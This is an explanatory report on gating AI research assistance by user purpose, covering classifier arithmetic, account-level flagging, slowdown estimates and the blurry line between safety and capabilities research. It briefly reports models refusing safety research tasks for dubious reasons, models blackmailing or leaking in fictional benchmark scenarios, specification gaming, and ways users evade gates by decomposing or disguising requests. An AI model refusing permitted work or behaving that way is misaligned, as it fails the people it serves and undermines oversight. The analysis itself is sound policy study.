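# Gating AI research assistance by user purpose: evidence from dual-use science oversight

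## What it means to gate research help by purpose

Gating by purpose means granting, limiting or refusing an AI model's help according to what the user wants it for. Companies that sell access to AI models already restrict help in biology and computer security, where the same answer can serve a defender or an attacker. This report concerns help with AI research itself, including capabilities research, which is meant to make AI systems more powerful or cheaper to build, and safety research, which is meant to make them more reliable, understandable, controllable or resistant to misuse. A provider (a company that runs a model and lets others use it) might try to give safety researchers its full help while holding back help with capabilities research. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic put a gate of roughly this kind on its public model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026.

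### How AI models help with AI research

Much of AI research is laborious. To improve a model, a team has to think of a change, write code to test it, run the test on expensive hardware, interpret the result and then fit the successful idea into a large training run. Agents, which are AI models that carry out many steps on their own with tools such as a code editor, now take part in most of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the tasks that the company's researchers give agents into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agent use grew in every phase between January and August 2026, though high-level planning remained a minimal share of that use.

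Much of the help is with code. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Agents also help keep training runs going. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an Anthropic engineer gave Claude little more than access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting after another, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The work would normally take two or three days.

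Anthropic tests each new model on the same experimental task, which is to make a small AI training program run as fast as possible while still passing its correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about fifty-two-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People still do more of the design of training runs, but agents contribute there too. Researchers interviewed for a November OpenAI report said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for the pretraining (the long first stage of training) of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

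The same OpenAI report estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may not explain the whole rise. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from about 1% early in the year, but did none of it fully autonomously. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Performance is also uneven across tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

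How much all this speeds up AI progress is much less certain. The Rundown AI reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance likely explains most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could accelerate other developers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) records no significant end-to-end acceleration at Google, although some components of the work are becoming automated. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence in this area depends almost entirely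 on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's estimate, arguing that a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to give them more computing power as well, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to under half. The argument uses a simple formula in which progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for research. Doubling L while C stays fixed multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.46, not by 2. If the formula is roughly right, a provider that withholds its model's labour reduces the refused user's pace by a smaller proportion than it reduces their labour. The published figures also describe companies' own staff using their own models, whereas a gate on a public model affects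 outside customers.

### Why help safety research and not capabilities research

The wish to treat capabilities and safety research differently comes from a worry about timing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), describes as plausible a feedback loop in which AI systems automate research that yields more and better AI systems, which then automate still more research. People would then have very little calendar time to notice a problem and react. As part of the response, the paper proposes that AI take on more safety work too. OpenAI likewise expects that an automated researcher could work on alignment (getting an AI system to act as its developers intend), but adds that it cannot assume safety will keep pace. Anthropic has said, in a passage quoted by The Decoder, that the world should have the option of slowing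 or pausing frontier development (work on the most advanced models) so that alignment research can keep up. A gate by purpose would be a partial and private version of that slowdown, withholding AI help from capabilities research while letting safety research continue at full speed.

Safety research stands to gain from AI assistance. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked on an open question in the field, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of roughly $18,000. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and Anthropic concedes that the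 result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents succeeded by proposing hypotheses, testing them and comparing results. Capabilities research uses the same methods, so a provider cannot give a model the skills for safety research without also equipping it for capabilities research.

The two categories also overlap in a company's own accounts. Reuters reported that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. If work advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) also prefer to err in this direction. They want a definition that could support limits on companies' computing power, but they consider the boundary too fuzzy to track real effects exactly, so they would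 rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than leave harmful work out. That error is tolerable in a computing budget, but in a gate it would turn away some of the safety researchers the gate is meant to serve.

### Identity, content and purpose

A gate can depend on who the user is, what the request contains, and what the user means to do with the answer. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, uses an example from biology to show how these differ. A vaccine researcher might ask what features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. Wybitul argues that in this grey zone the harm depends on who is asking and why, and that neither can be determined from the wording of the request.

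Such requests are common in AI research. Suppose a user asks for help debugging a reward model, which scores another model's answers so that training can push that model towards answers that score well. This reward model gives long answers high scores whether or not they are correct. The user uploads the code, and the AI assistant finds that the script adds up a score for every word when it should take a single score at the end. A safety researcher may want the fix because a model trained on the faulty scores would learn to pad its answers, while a team building a rival to the leading models may want it because training on sound scores yields a stronger product. Both need the same few lines of code, and one engineer could easily have both aims.

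Of the three, identity has the most conventional checks, such as comparing a passport with a face or writing to the user's university. The provider can also check the content of the request, which is on its own servers, by having a second reader judge whether it concerns a reward model. Either check can fail, since people lend accounts and disguise code, but both concern facts that exist when the request is made. The purpose concerns what will happen later, on someone else's machines. To assess it, the provider has only what the user says and what it can infer from the employer's business or the rest of the uploaded code, and those inferences rely on evidence about identity and content.

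Wybitul recognises that an adversary can easily fabricate the context a system takes from a conversation, so the proposal relies on credentials that are hard to fake, such as an institutional affiliation or a government certificate. In biology, a certificate for handling dangerous pathogens at least shows that someone has vetted the holder for that kind of work. AI research has no established equivalent, and an affiliation is a poor way to distinguish safety researchers from capabilities researchers when the same company employs both, sometimes on the same team.

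### The steps of a gate

Most gates that a provider could build have the same parts, and the reward-model request can pass through them in order.

Gating begins with an identity check. The provider may ask for only an email address and a payment card, or also for identity documents and proof of employment. Wybitul estimates that established identity services have a one-time cost of under $2 per user, and expects them mainly to deter abuse and leave a trail for investigators. Providers can also use a thorough check to grant verified access, which gives users model capabilities that are blocked for the public.

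Next the user declares a purpose, perhaps by writing "studying how models exploit faulty rewards" on an application form. Anyone can write that, but the declaration gives the provider something to compare with the user's later conduct, and grounds for closing the account if the two don't match.

A classifier is a separate automated system that reads requests or outputs and flags those in a restricted category. Shah and colleagues describe classifiers that produce a probability of harm, and the provider must choose the probability at which the gate acts. A lower threshold catches more restricted requests but also produces more false positives, which are permitted requests wrongly flagged. Wybitul cites one existing system that wrongly refuses around 0.5% of queries. Classifiers have to work fast, so they are sometimes less capable than the model they guard, and adversaries can exploit the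 difference. In the reward model example, a good classifier could probably recognise the subject, but whether the repair will serve safety is a separate judgement, and the code may contain no evidence for it.

The provider then decides whether to allow the request, refuse it or fall back to a weaker model. Anthropic used fallbacks for biology on Claude Fable 5, sending requests in areas such as virology and toxicology to its Opus 5 model. One update to these safeguards cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, and users were due to see far fewer on everyday health and educational questions. This suggests that many of the earlier fallbacks were false positives. A fallback hinders wrongly flagged users less than a refusal would, but it also withholds less from correctly flagged users, since a weaker model might well find the bug in the reward model too.

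Monitoring continues after the decision because a single request reveals little. An adversary can break a forbidden task into a series of questions that each look harmless, which Wybitul calls a decomposition attack. A provider that keeps records can review the whole series, and Shah and colleagues suggest restricting users who often trigger the monitors. If the user who declared a study of faulty rewards spends the next month asking how to train a large model across thousands of chips, that pattern is evidence against the declared purpose, but not proof.

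The last step is appeal, in which a person reviews a decision that the user thinks is mistaken. Wybitul's proposal includes a similar step, interim manual approval for legitimate researchers in countries where the required certificate does not exist. An appeal can work only if users know that the gate has acted on their request and can give the reviewer information that the classifier did not have.

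The order of the checks can vary. In Wybitul's design, the system classifies the output first and requests credentials only when it detects a restricted category, so most users never face an identity check.

### Three older regimes

Governments and businesses have screened people and their purposes in other fields for decades, and three of those regimes are close enough to compare.

In the life sciences, institutions and funders review legitimate research whose results someone could also use to cause serious harm, such as an experiment that makes a pathogen spread more easily. This dual-use review is a fair comparison for gating AI research help by purpose because in both cases the same method can have beneficial and harmful uses.

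Export licensing rules require companies and universities to get government permission before sharing certain technical knowledge with foreign recipients. US law treats releasing such knowledge to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. These rules resemble a gate on AI help because they cover instruction and advice as well as goods, and because officials ask who will use the knowledge and for what.

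Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require businesses such as banks to verify who their customers are, understand why they want the service, and monitor whether their conduct fits that purpose. These rules are the closest match to an AI provider's position because private firms screen very large numbers of customers themselves and have to start from what those customers tell them.

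## The arguments for gating and the arithmetic of screening

The idea behind gating by purpose is older than the AI models it would apply to. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the world probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because there are many independent powers and surveillance is limited. An imperfect ban is good enough for some technologies, but for something like self-replicating nanorobots, a single breach could be fatal. Since people do have some influence over how fast different technologies develop and which arrives first, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For instance, vaccines and antiviral drugs should come before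 new biological weapons.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into a principle for research funders, regulators and companies. Their summary of the paper, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, sorts technologies into four categories. Risk-increasing technologies cause harm or could cause a catastrophe. Safety technologies modify a risky technology so that it does less harm, while defensive technologies reduce the danger without changing the risky technology. Substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk. A supporter of gating would class capabilities research as risk-increasing. Alignment methods would be a safety technology, since they change the AI system, and hardening software against AI-run attacks would be a defensive one.

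The principle is useful only if someone can tell in advance which technologies will raise or lower a risk, and can then change when they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. A gate has to meet both conditions for each request. The provider has to recognise when a user is asking for help with capabilities research, and withholding that help has to delay the result. The forum post *Thinking Out Loud* quotes the paper's warning that delay may be difficult unless one actor or a few coordinating actors lead the technology.

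*Differential Technology Development*, a later chapter by Sandberg, one of the paper's co-authors, reviews past attempts to restrict technologies and finds that none was completely effective. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision. They tend to fail when the technology is light and portable, the incentives are strong and many parties are involved. AI research fits both descriptions in part. Training a leading model takes a lot of visible hardware, but advice on how to train one is only text and code, and demand for it is high.

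Bostrom's principle does not by itself imply that AI should slow down. He listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up because, he argued, people will have to face its dangers eventually and having it early would help with other threats. Sandberg sets out a similar argument and describes it as widely debated, but also thinks disaster is likely if powerful AI arrives before anyone has a way to ensure its safety. Someone who supports gating on the basis of Bostrom's principle has to accept Sandberg's claim about disaster and also believe that extra time would produce better safety methods.

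### Speeding up less careful developers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains a narrower argument about which developers get faster. Even if the company keeps the direct risks of its own models low, it may be helping others build equally dangerous systems sooner, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". Anthropic names several ways this could happen. Rivals could distil its models by training their own on Claude's outputs. Its intellectual property could leak, or others could work out its methods by studying its models. Its commercial success could draw investment into the field, and its demand for computing power could increase the supply.

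This list does not include customers who ask Claude for help with their research. Anthropic extended the argument to them in June, when it cited the February passage as its reason for limiting Claude Fable 5's help with frontier model development. Anthropic noted that its terms of service already forbade customers from building competing models with Claude. A contract mainly restrains people who intend to keep it, and Anthropic argued that classifiers would also keep Claude from speeding up the developers most willing to break the terms.

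Anthropic says it is unsure whether faster AI progress is bad on balance. Faster progress leaves less time to study systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, and less time for governments to adapt. But the company suggests that it could preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It might also bring highly advanced AI into a world where computing hardware is still fairly scarce, which would limit how abruptly progress could then accelerate. A gate on a public model could narrow democracies' lead as easily as protect it, because it slows customers in democratic countries too.

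Formal work on technology races partly supports the worry about weaker safeguards. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled states that can deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind (the laggard) is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Holding the laggard back would then keep the shared risk down. But when the rivals are highly hostile and the laggard is capable, it may use the technology while still behind. Many people would describe competition between the leading AI developers in those terms.

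### Objections and replies

A gate lets the provider do research faster relative to others, because its own researchers keep full use of the model while rivals, universities and open-source developers lose part of it. Sandberg notes that incumbent industries have often tried to hold back competitors with arguments about the public interest. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because of lobbying by the dairy industry. Anthropic warns in the *Risk Report* that rapid automated research could disrupt the balance of power within and between nations, and a gate could add to that danger if it left one company with the fastest research.

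Supporters can accept that the gate gives its owner a speed advantage and argue that this is desirable when the owner is more careful than its rivals. Bostrom made a similar exception for countries, welcoming advances that help attack and defence equally if a responsible country makes them. Anthropic believes that staying at the frontier lets it make safety practices cheap enough for others to adopt and gives it credibility with policymakers. But every developer can cast itself as the responsible one. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the restriction by arguing that Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to want anyone else developing frontier models with its product, even if those reasons are partly competitive. That may entitle a company to run a gate, but it gives no reason to think the gate makes AI safer.

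Critics can also object that the burden falls mainly on honest users. A researcher who describes a project accurately triggers the classifier and loses the stronger model, while someone who wants to evade the gate can rename a few variables and call the training run coursework. Anthropic's point about people who ignore its terms is a fair answer to crude violations, but a weaker one to careful disguise. Supporters have a better reply in Sandberg's argument that research and commerce respond to restrictions more than criminals do, because researchers usually work openly and want funding and prestige, and businesses avoid lawsuits. Much capabilities research takes place in organisations of this kind, so a gate could have some effect even if it doesn't stop every determined evader.

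A gate can also hinder safety researchers, who need strong models both to study and to help with their experiments. Anthropic expects the equivalent of dozens of full-time outside researchers to be looking for serious misalignment in its deployed models at any given time, and it counts this work among its safeguards. Models sometimes refuse to help with safety research even without a gate. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to take part in certain safety research tasks for dubious reasons, although Anthropic calls these refusals rare in ordinary use and easy to circumvent.

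A provider might respond by exempting vetted safety researchers or by restricting only a narrow range of work. Anthropic says its classifiers target work such as pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design, and it expects them not to affect the vast majority of AI research. Either remedy works only as well as the provider can tell the two kinds of research apart.

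Sandberg would rather speed up safety work than try to slow risky technologies. One willing funder is enough to start a safety project, even if all the others mistakenly turn it down, whereas discouraging a risky technology requires everyone to hold back. An AI provider could follow this advice by giving safety researchers free computing power and early access, without changing anyone else's access. Mistakes in choosing recipients would waste some of the subsidy but would not take a tool away from anyone. Supporters of gating would answer that the same models would still speed up capabilities research, perhaps more than safety research, since more people work on capabilities.

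### Why most flags would be wrong

A provider that accepts the case for gating still has to find capabilities research among all its customers' requests, and few of those requests involve it. The inputs in the following examples are illustrative.

A provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 300, or 0.03%, are targets. (The scale of this figure comes from Anthropic's estimate, quoted by Zvi, of how much traffic the first version of its limits on frontier model development would affect.) The classifier catches 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It therefore flags 285 targets and 9,997 of the other 999,700 requests. Fewer than 3% of these 10,282 flags are correct. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would need about 860 hours.

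In general, let *b* be the share of requests that are targets (the base rate), *t* the share of targets that the classifier catches, and *f* the false-positive rate. The share of flags that are right is

*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Because *b* is so small, the share of flags that are right depends almost entirely on *f*, the false-positive rate. Catching every target instead of 95% of them would raise that share only from 2.8% to 2.9%. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.03% for half the flags to be right, and to about 0.003% for nine in ten to be right. The existing system that Wybitul cites wrongly refuses around 0.5% of queries, so on these numbers about 5% of its flags would be right.

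A tighter definition of capabilities research should spare many users, but it helps less than it might seem to because it also makes the targets rarer. The classifier then needs lower error rates to keep the same share of its flags right. If the targets in the example were ten times as common, 22% of the flags would be right at the same error rates.

A provider can also reduce false positives by raising the threshold, but more targets then get through. If a higher threshold caught only half of the targets but cut the false-positive rate to 0.05%, the gate would flag 150 targets and about 500 other requests, so 23% of its flags would be right. With Fable 5, Anthropic instead prioritized the robustness and coverage of its classifiers so that it could launch sooner, and promised to work on their precision afterwards.

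The precision a gate needs depends on what happens after a flag. If a flagged request goes to a slightly weaker model, about 10,000 harmless requests in a million get somewhat worse answers, which a provider may decide to accept. Suspending accounts based on flags that are wrong 97 times in 100 would be much harder to defend.

### Judging accounts over time

The provider can do much better if it judges whole accounts. Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each, and all 300 targets come from ten accounts, thirty from each. The provider acts only when an account has collected ten flags. An ordinary account gets one flag on average, and its chance of collecting ten by accident is less than one in ten million. A target account gets about 29 on average. The same classifier now identifies the target accounts almost perfectly, although each of them gets several full-strength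 answers before the provider acts.

This result assumes that the classifier's errors are independent. But a classifier that mistakes one of a researcher's requests for capabilities research will probably mistake the next one too, because it concerns the same project. Safety researchers are especially likely to be misclassified repeatedly, since many of their requests, like the one about the reward model, could equally come from a capabilities team. Suppose that fifty of the 10,000 accounts belong to safety researchers, that thirty of each researcher's hundred requests resemble the targets' requests, and that the classifier flags half of those thirty. About 49 of the fifty researchers would reach ten flags, so the provider would act against 59 accounts, including the ten it was looking for.

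These errors would hardly show in the classifier's average performance. The 1,500 lookalike requests make up 0.15% of the traffic, so flagging half of them would raise the overall false-positive rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. To learn how its gate affects safety research, a provider would have to measure the error rate on safety researchers' own requests.

Raising the threshold to 23 flags would clear nearly all the safety researchers in this example and still catch the ten target accounts. It would also make evasion easier, because a team that spread its thirty requests over five accounts would collect only six or seven flags on each.

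### How much a gate would slow the field

Anthropic wants the world to be able to slow frontier development, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that the company understates the barriers to controlling the technology. A simple model, again with illustrative inputs, gives a rough idea of what one provider's gate might achieve.

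Suppose that AI help makes every frontier developer 1.5 times as fast as it would be without it. The users whom the gate affects do 40% of frontier research, and fallback to a weaker model cuts their speed-up to 1.4. The provider itself, and developers with strong models of their own, do the other 60% and carry on as before. The pace of the whole field is then

0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1.4 = 1.46

instead of 1.5, which is a slowdown of about 2.7%. Research that would have taken a year would take about ten days longer. Substitution, in which refused users get comparable help elsewhere, would reduce even this.

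The figure of 1.5 has some evidence behind it, but the 40% and the 1.4 are guesses. In the February report, 16 members of Anthropic's technical staff estimated how much Claude Opus 4.6 raised their productivity. Their answers ran from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as productive, which in Tadepalli's formula does not double the pace of research. By August, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's October assessment implies a figure somewhat above 1.5, and Tadepalli's correction implies one somewhat below.

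The slowdown equals the affected users' share of research multiplied by the fraction of their speed that they lose. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Changed assumption | Slowdown of the field |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| The gate catches only 95% of the affected work | 2.5% |
| Affected users do 10% of frontier research | 0.7% |
| Fallback cuts their speed-up only to 1.45 | 1.3% |
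| Affected users lose all AI help | 13.3% |
| Half the affected work moves to an equally good model | 1.3% |
| The speed-ups apply to labour only, as in Tadepalli's formula | 1.5% |

The slowdown depends mostly on how much speed refused users lose, which in turn depends on how far the provider's best model is ahead of the next best one they can get. Improving the catch rate would make little difference. The field would slow by 13% only if there were no other useful model. A provider with a long lead could slow the field noticeably, but even a perfectly accurate classifier would not let a provider do so if its rivals sold something nearly as good.

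The gate would change the relative positions of developers more than the pace of the field. In the basic version of the model, the provider's own researchers initially work at the same speed as the affected users and end up working about 7% faster.

The gate would slow capabilities research by 2.7%, so safety research gains ground only if it slows by less. Suppose that outsiders who rely on the public model do 80% of safety research, and that false flags cut their speed-up from 1.5 to 1.45. Safety research would then also slow by 2.7%. On these numbers, safety gains ground only if the average outside safety researcher loses less than half as much speed as the capabilities researchers the gate targets.

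## Telling safety research from capabilities research

Measuring a gate's false-positive rate only makes sense if every request either is or isn't capabilities research. Some projects might be impossible to classify even for a judge who had read all the code, knew what the researchers privately hoped for and could consult any expert. In that case, a better classifier would not help with those projects, and a provider would have to decide what its rule meant before it could measure how well the rule worked.

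### Four criteria

Whoever decides whether a project is safety or capabilities research could base the decision on the researchers' intent, the technique they use, the work's likely effect on safety relative to capability, or the institution they belong to.

Intention is the most natural test, since people usually define safety research as work meant to make AI safer, but people without that intention can also produce useful safety results. In 1981 and 1982, computer scientist Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko won the US championship of a role-playing game by exploiting a loophole in its rules. The forum post *Unintentional AI safety research* treats this as an inadvertent demonstration of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its objective as written but defeats the objective's purpose. One reader objects to the intention test for a different reason, commenting on the post *Defining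 alignment research* that it would be odd if someone could study all of Chris Olah's influential work on the insides of neural networks and still not know whether it was alignment research. For a gate, the more serious failure is a sincere safety project that ends up making AI products much better.

Technique is easier to observe because it shows in the code. *Defining alignment research* leans towards this criterion, valuing work that concentrates on worst-case misbehaviour or seeks a scientific understanding of neural networks. But the same technique can serve both safety and capabilities. In 2018 OpenAI researchers proposed debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, as a way to keep AI aligned with human goals. *Alignment and capabilities* points out that debate also made image classification more accurate. The post attributes the overlap to a common definition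 of alignment as getting a system to do what its programmer intends. A chess engine's programmer intends it to win, so by this definition an engine that wins more often is both more capable and better aligned.

Judging a project by its expected effect comes closest to the purpose of a gate. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) ask whether a project improves the balance between safety and capability, and call its unwanted contributions to general capability "capabilities externalities". Their example of a good project is anomaly detection, or noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Some methods improve anomaly detection without making the model more accurate in general.

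Even a fully informed judge may be unable to predict a project's effect. Researchers created GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, hoping it would help the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Other researchers now use it to measure how capable models are. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), for instance, combines it with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, for this purpose. The judge could not have learned from the project's files how others would later use the questions.

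Another difficulty is deciding how to combine a project's different effects on safety. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* argues that comparing progress on capabilities with progress on alignment reduces many different quantities to a single number. A more capable system may cause fewer accidents but do more damage when misused. To decide whether a project that makes systems more capable improves safety overall, the judge has to weigh accidents against misuse, and information about the project can't determine those weights.

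A researcher's institution is the easiest criterion to check and probably the crudest. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes "safety by association", where work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher counts as safety research by default, even if it would be an ordinary capabilities paper with a different framing and author list. The criterion also misses many safety researchers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a survey of papers at three large machine-learning conferences, examined the full text of 954 safety papers from 2026 and found a link to a known safety organisation or funder in only 150. Even allowing for the estimated 10% of affiliations that the search missed, a gate that trusted only those organisations would have excluded the researchers behind more than four-fifths of the papers.

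### What safety benchmarks measure

Ren and colleagues wanted to use measurement instead of verbal argument to decide what counts as safety research. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and put every test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination explained about 71% of the variation in the scores, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score.

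Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the same models on several safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always meant safer, and compared each ranking with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

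| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in oversight experiments) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
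| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied followed capability closely, so a company could raise its safety scores just by training a larger model. They call presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing". They also found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would correlate with capability. For example, two measures of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, gave very different results. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of 20.1%, because the Brier score includes a second term that shrinks as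 accuracy rises.

These numbers are only indirectly relevant to a gate. They show how safety scores change as models become more capable, but a provider needs to know how a safety project will affect capability. A team could teach a model to avoid misconceptions without improving anything else, and its project would be harmless even though TruthfulQA scores track capability. Ren and colleagues recognise that the Brier score can work well for comparing calibration methods on one fixed model. But they doubt that researchers will keep using a benchmark this carefully once it becomes popular, and they cite work on image corruption, where later papers dropped the controls for capability.

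Newer measurements make the result look less stable. Wang and colleagues ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can identify unsafe behavior in records of agents' actions. When they scored models by their average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, the correlation with MMLU was 0.71. When they counted only how often a model correctly identified safe records, the correlation fell to 0.16, though it had been 0.85 among the first nine models they tested. A provider that used such correlations to decide which topics count as capabilities research could reach the opposite conclusion by changing the metric or adding a dozen models.

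More capable models can also score lower on safety benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge did better at ordinary agent tasks but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) mentions preliminary evidence from several other benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Some of this follows from what the benchmarks test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 could not produce a weapon design.

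### From alignment research to commercial chatbots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known case of safety research that proved to have great commercial value. People choose the better output from each pair a model produces. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then use its scores to train the main model. The method suits goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula.

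Paul Christiano was first author of the 2017 paper that prototyped reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, he later called it a "basic solution", meant to make it easier to work on harder alignment problems such as debate, so it was intended as safety research. But training a model on human preferences also makes it better at following instructions, which customers will pay for. OpenAI used human feedback to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and the method became a standard stage in building commercial chatbots.

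The project looks quite different under the effect criterion. Some AI papers include a standard questionnaire on the balance between safety and capability, and the version in *Representation Engineering* (2023) lists "helpfulness" and "executing clear instructions" among the goals of general capabilities research. Human feedback improved both of these qualities. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from specialised human feedback, acknowledges in its questionnaire answers that better reward modelling may further increase capabilities and so hasten the risks from advanced AI.

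People still disagree about how much reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) sped up AI. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) stands by the reasons for doing the work and answers arguments that it did more harm than good. Defenders say that other teams were already working on similar ways to make models follow instructions, and would have found this one or a cruder substitute once it mattered commercially. Some attribute ChatGPT's success to its simple interface, since programmers already had access to a similar model that caused less excitement.

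In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one participant attributed $50–125 billion of variation in AI investment to products such as ChatGPT. Another accepted a figure nearer $10 billion, or 2–5% of the total, and guessed that an increase of that size would bring artificial general intelligence forward by a week or two. Both had the published research and years of hindsight. They disagreed because a project's effect depends on what would have happened without it, which even a complete record of the project doesn't show.

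Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, raises a similar question. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and interpretability was the largest topic, at 35%. Yet *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that developers who understand their models better will also build new ones faster. *Representation Engineering* studies how to steer a model by adjusting its activations, the internal signals it computes. In the questionnaire, the paper answers that steering does not broadly improve capability, because it changes the behaviour of a model that otherwise stays the same. That seems right about steering itself, but it doesn't address what developers might learn from the results when they design the next model. Ren and colleagues could not test this because interpretability had no well-established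 benchmarks.

Capability evaluations, which test what models can do, are more directly dual-use. A published benchmark for long tasks can show a government that agents are close to doing a dangerous job unaided, but it also gives every developer a score to raise, even if the evaluator published it as a warning. Ren and colleagues describe these two uses as the main purposes of benchmarks in general.

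### How far labellers agree

Studies that sort AI papers into categories indicate roughly how consistently a reader could apply any of these criteria. Abstracts are a fairly easy test because researchers write them to tell readers what the work is about.

Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from their titles and abstracts, and a second model from another developer to classify samples of them again. The two models agreed on 95% of papers when sorting them into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.85. The question closest to purpose was whether safety or ethics was a real goal of a paper or only a side note. The models agreed on 85% of papers here, but kappa fell to 0.46. Part of that drop is a statistical effect, because the models judged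 safety or ethics to be a real goal of most papers, and kappa tends to be lower when most items fall into one category. A measure less sensitive to this gave 0.79.

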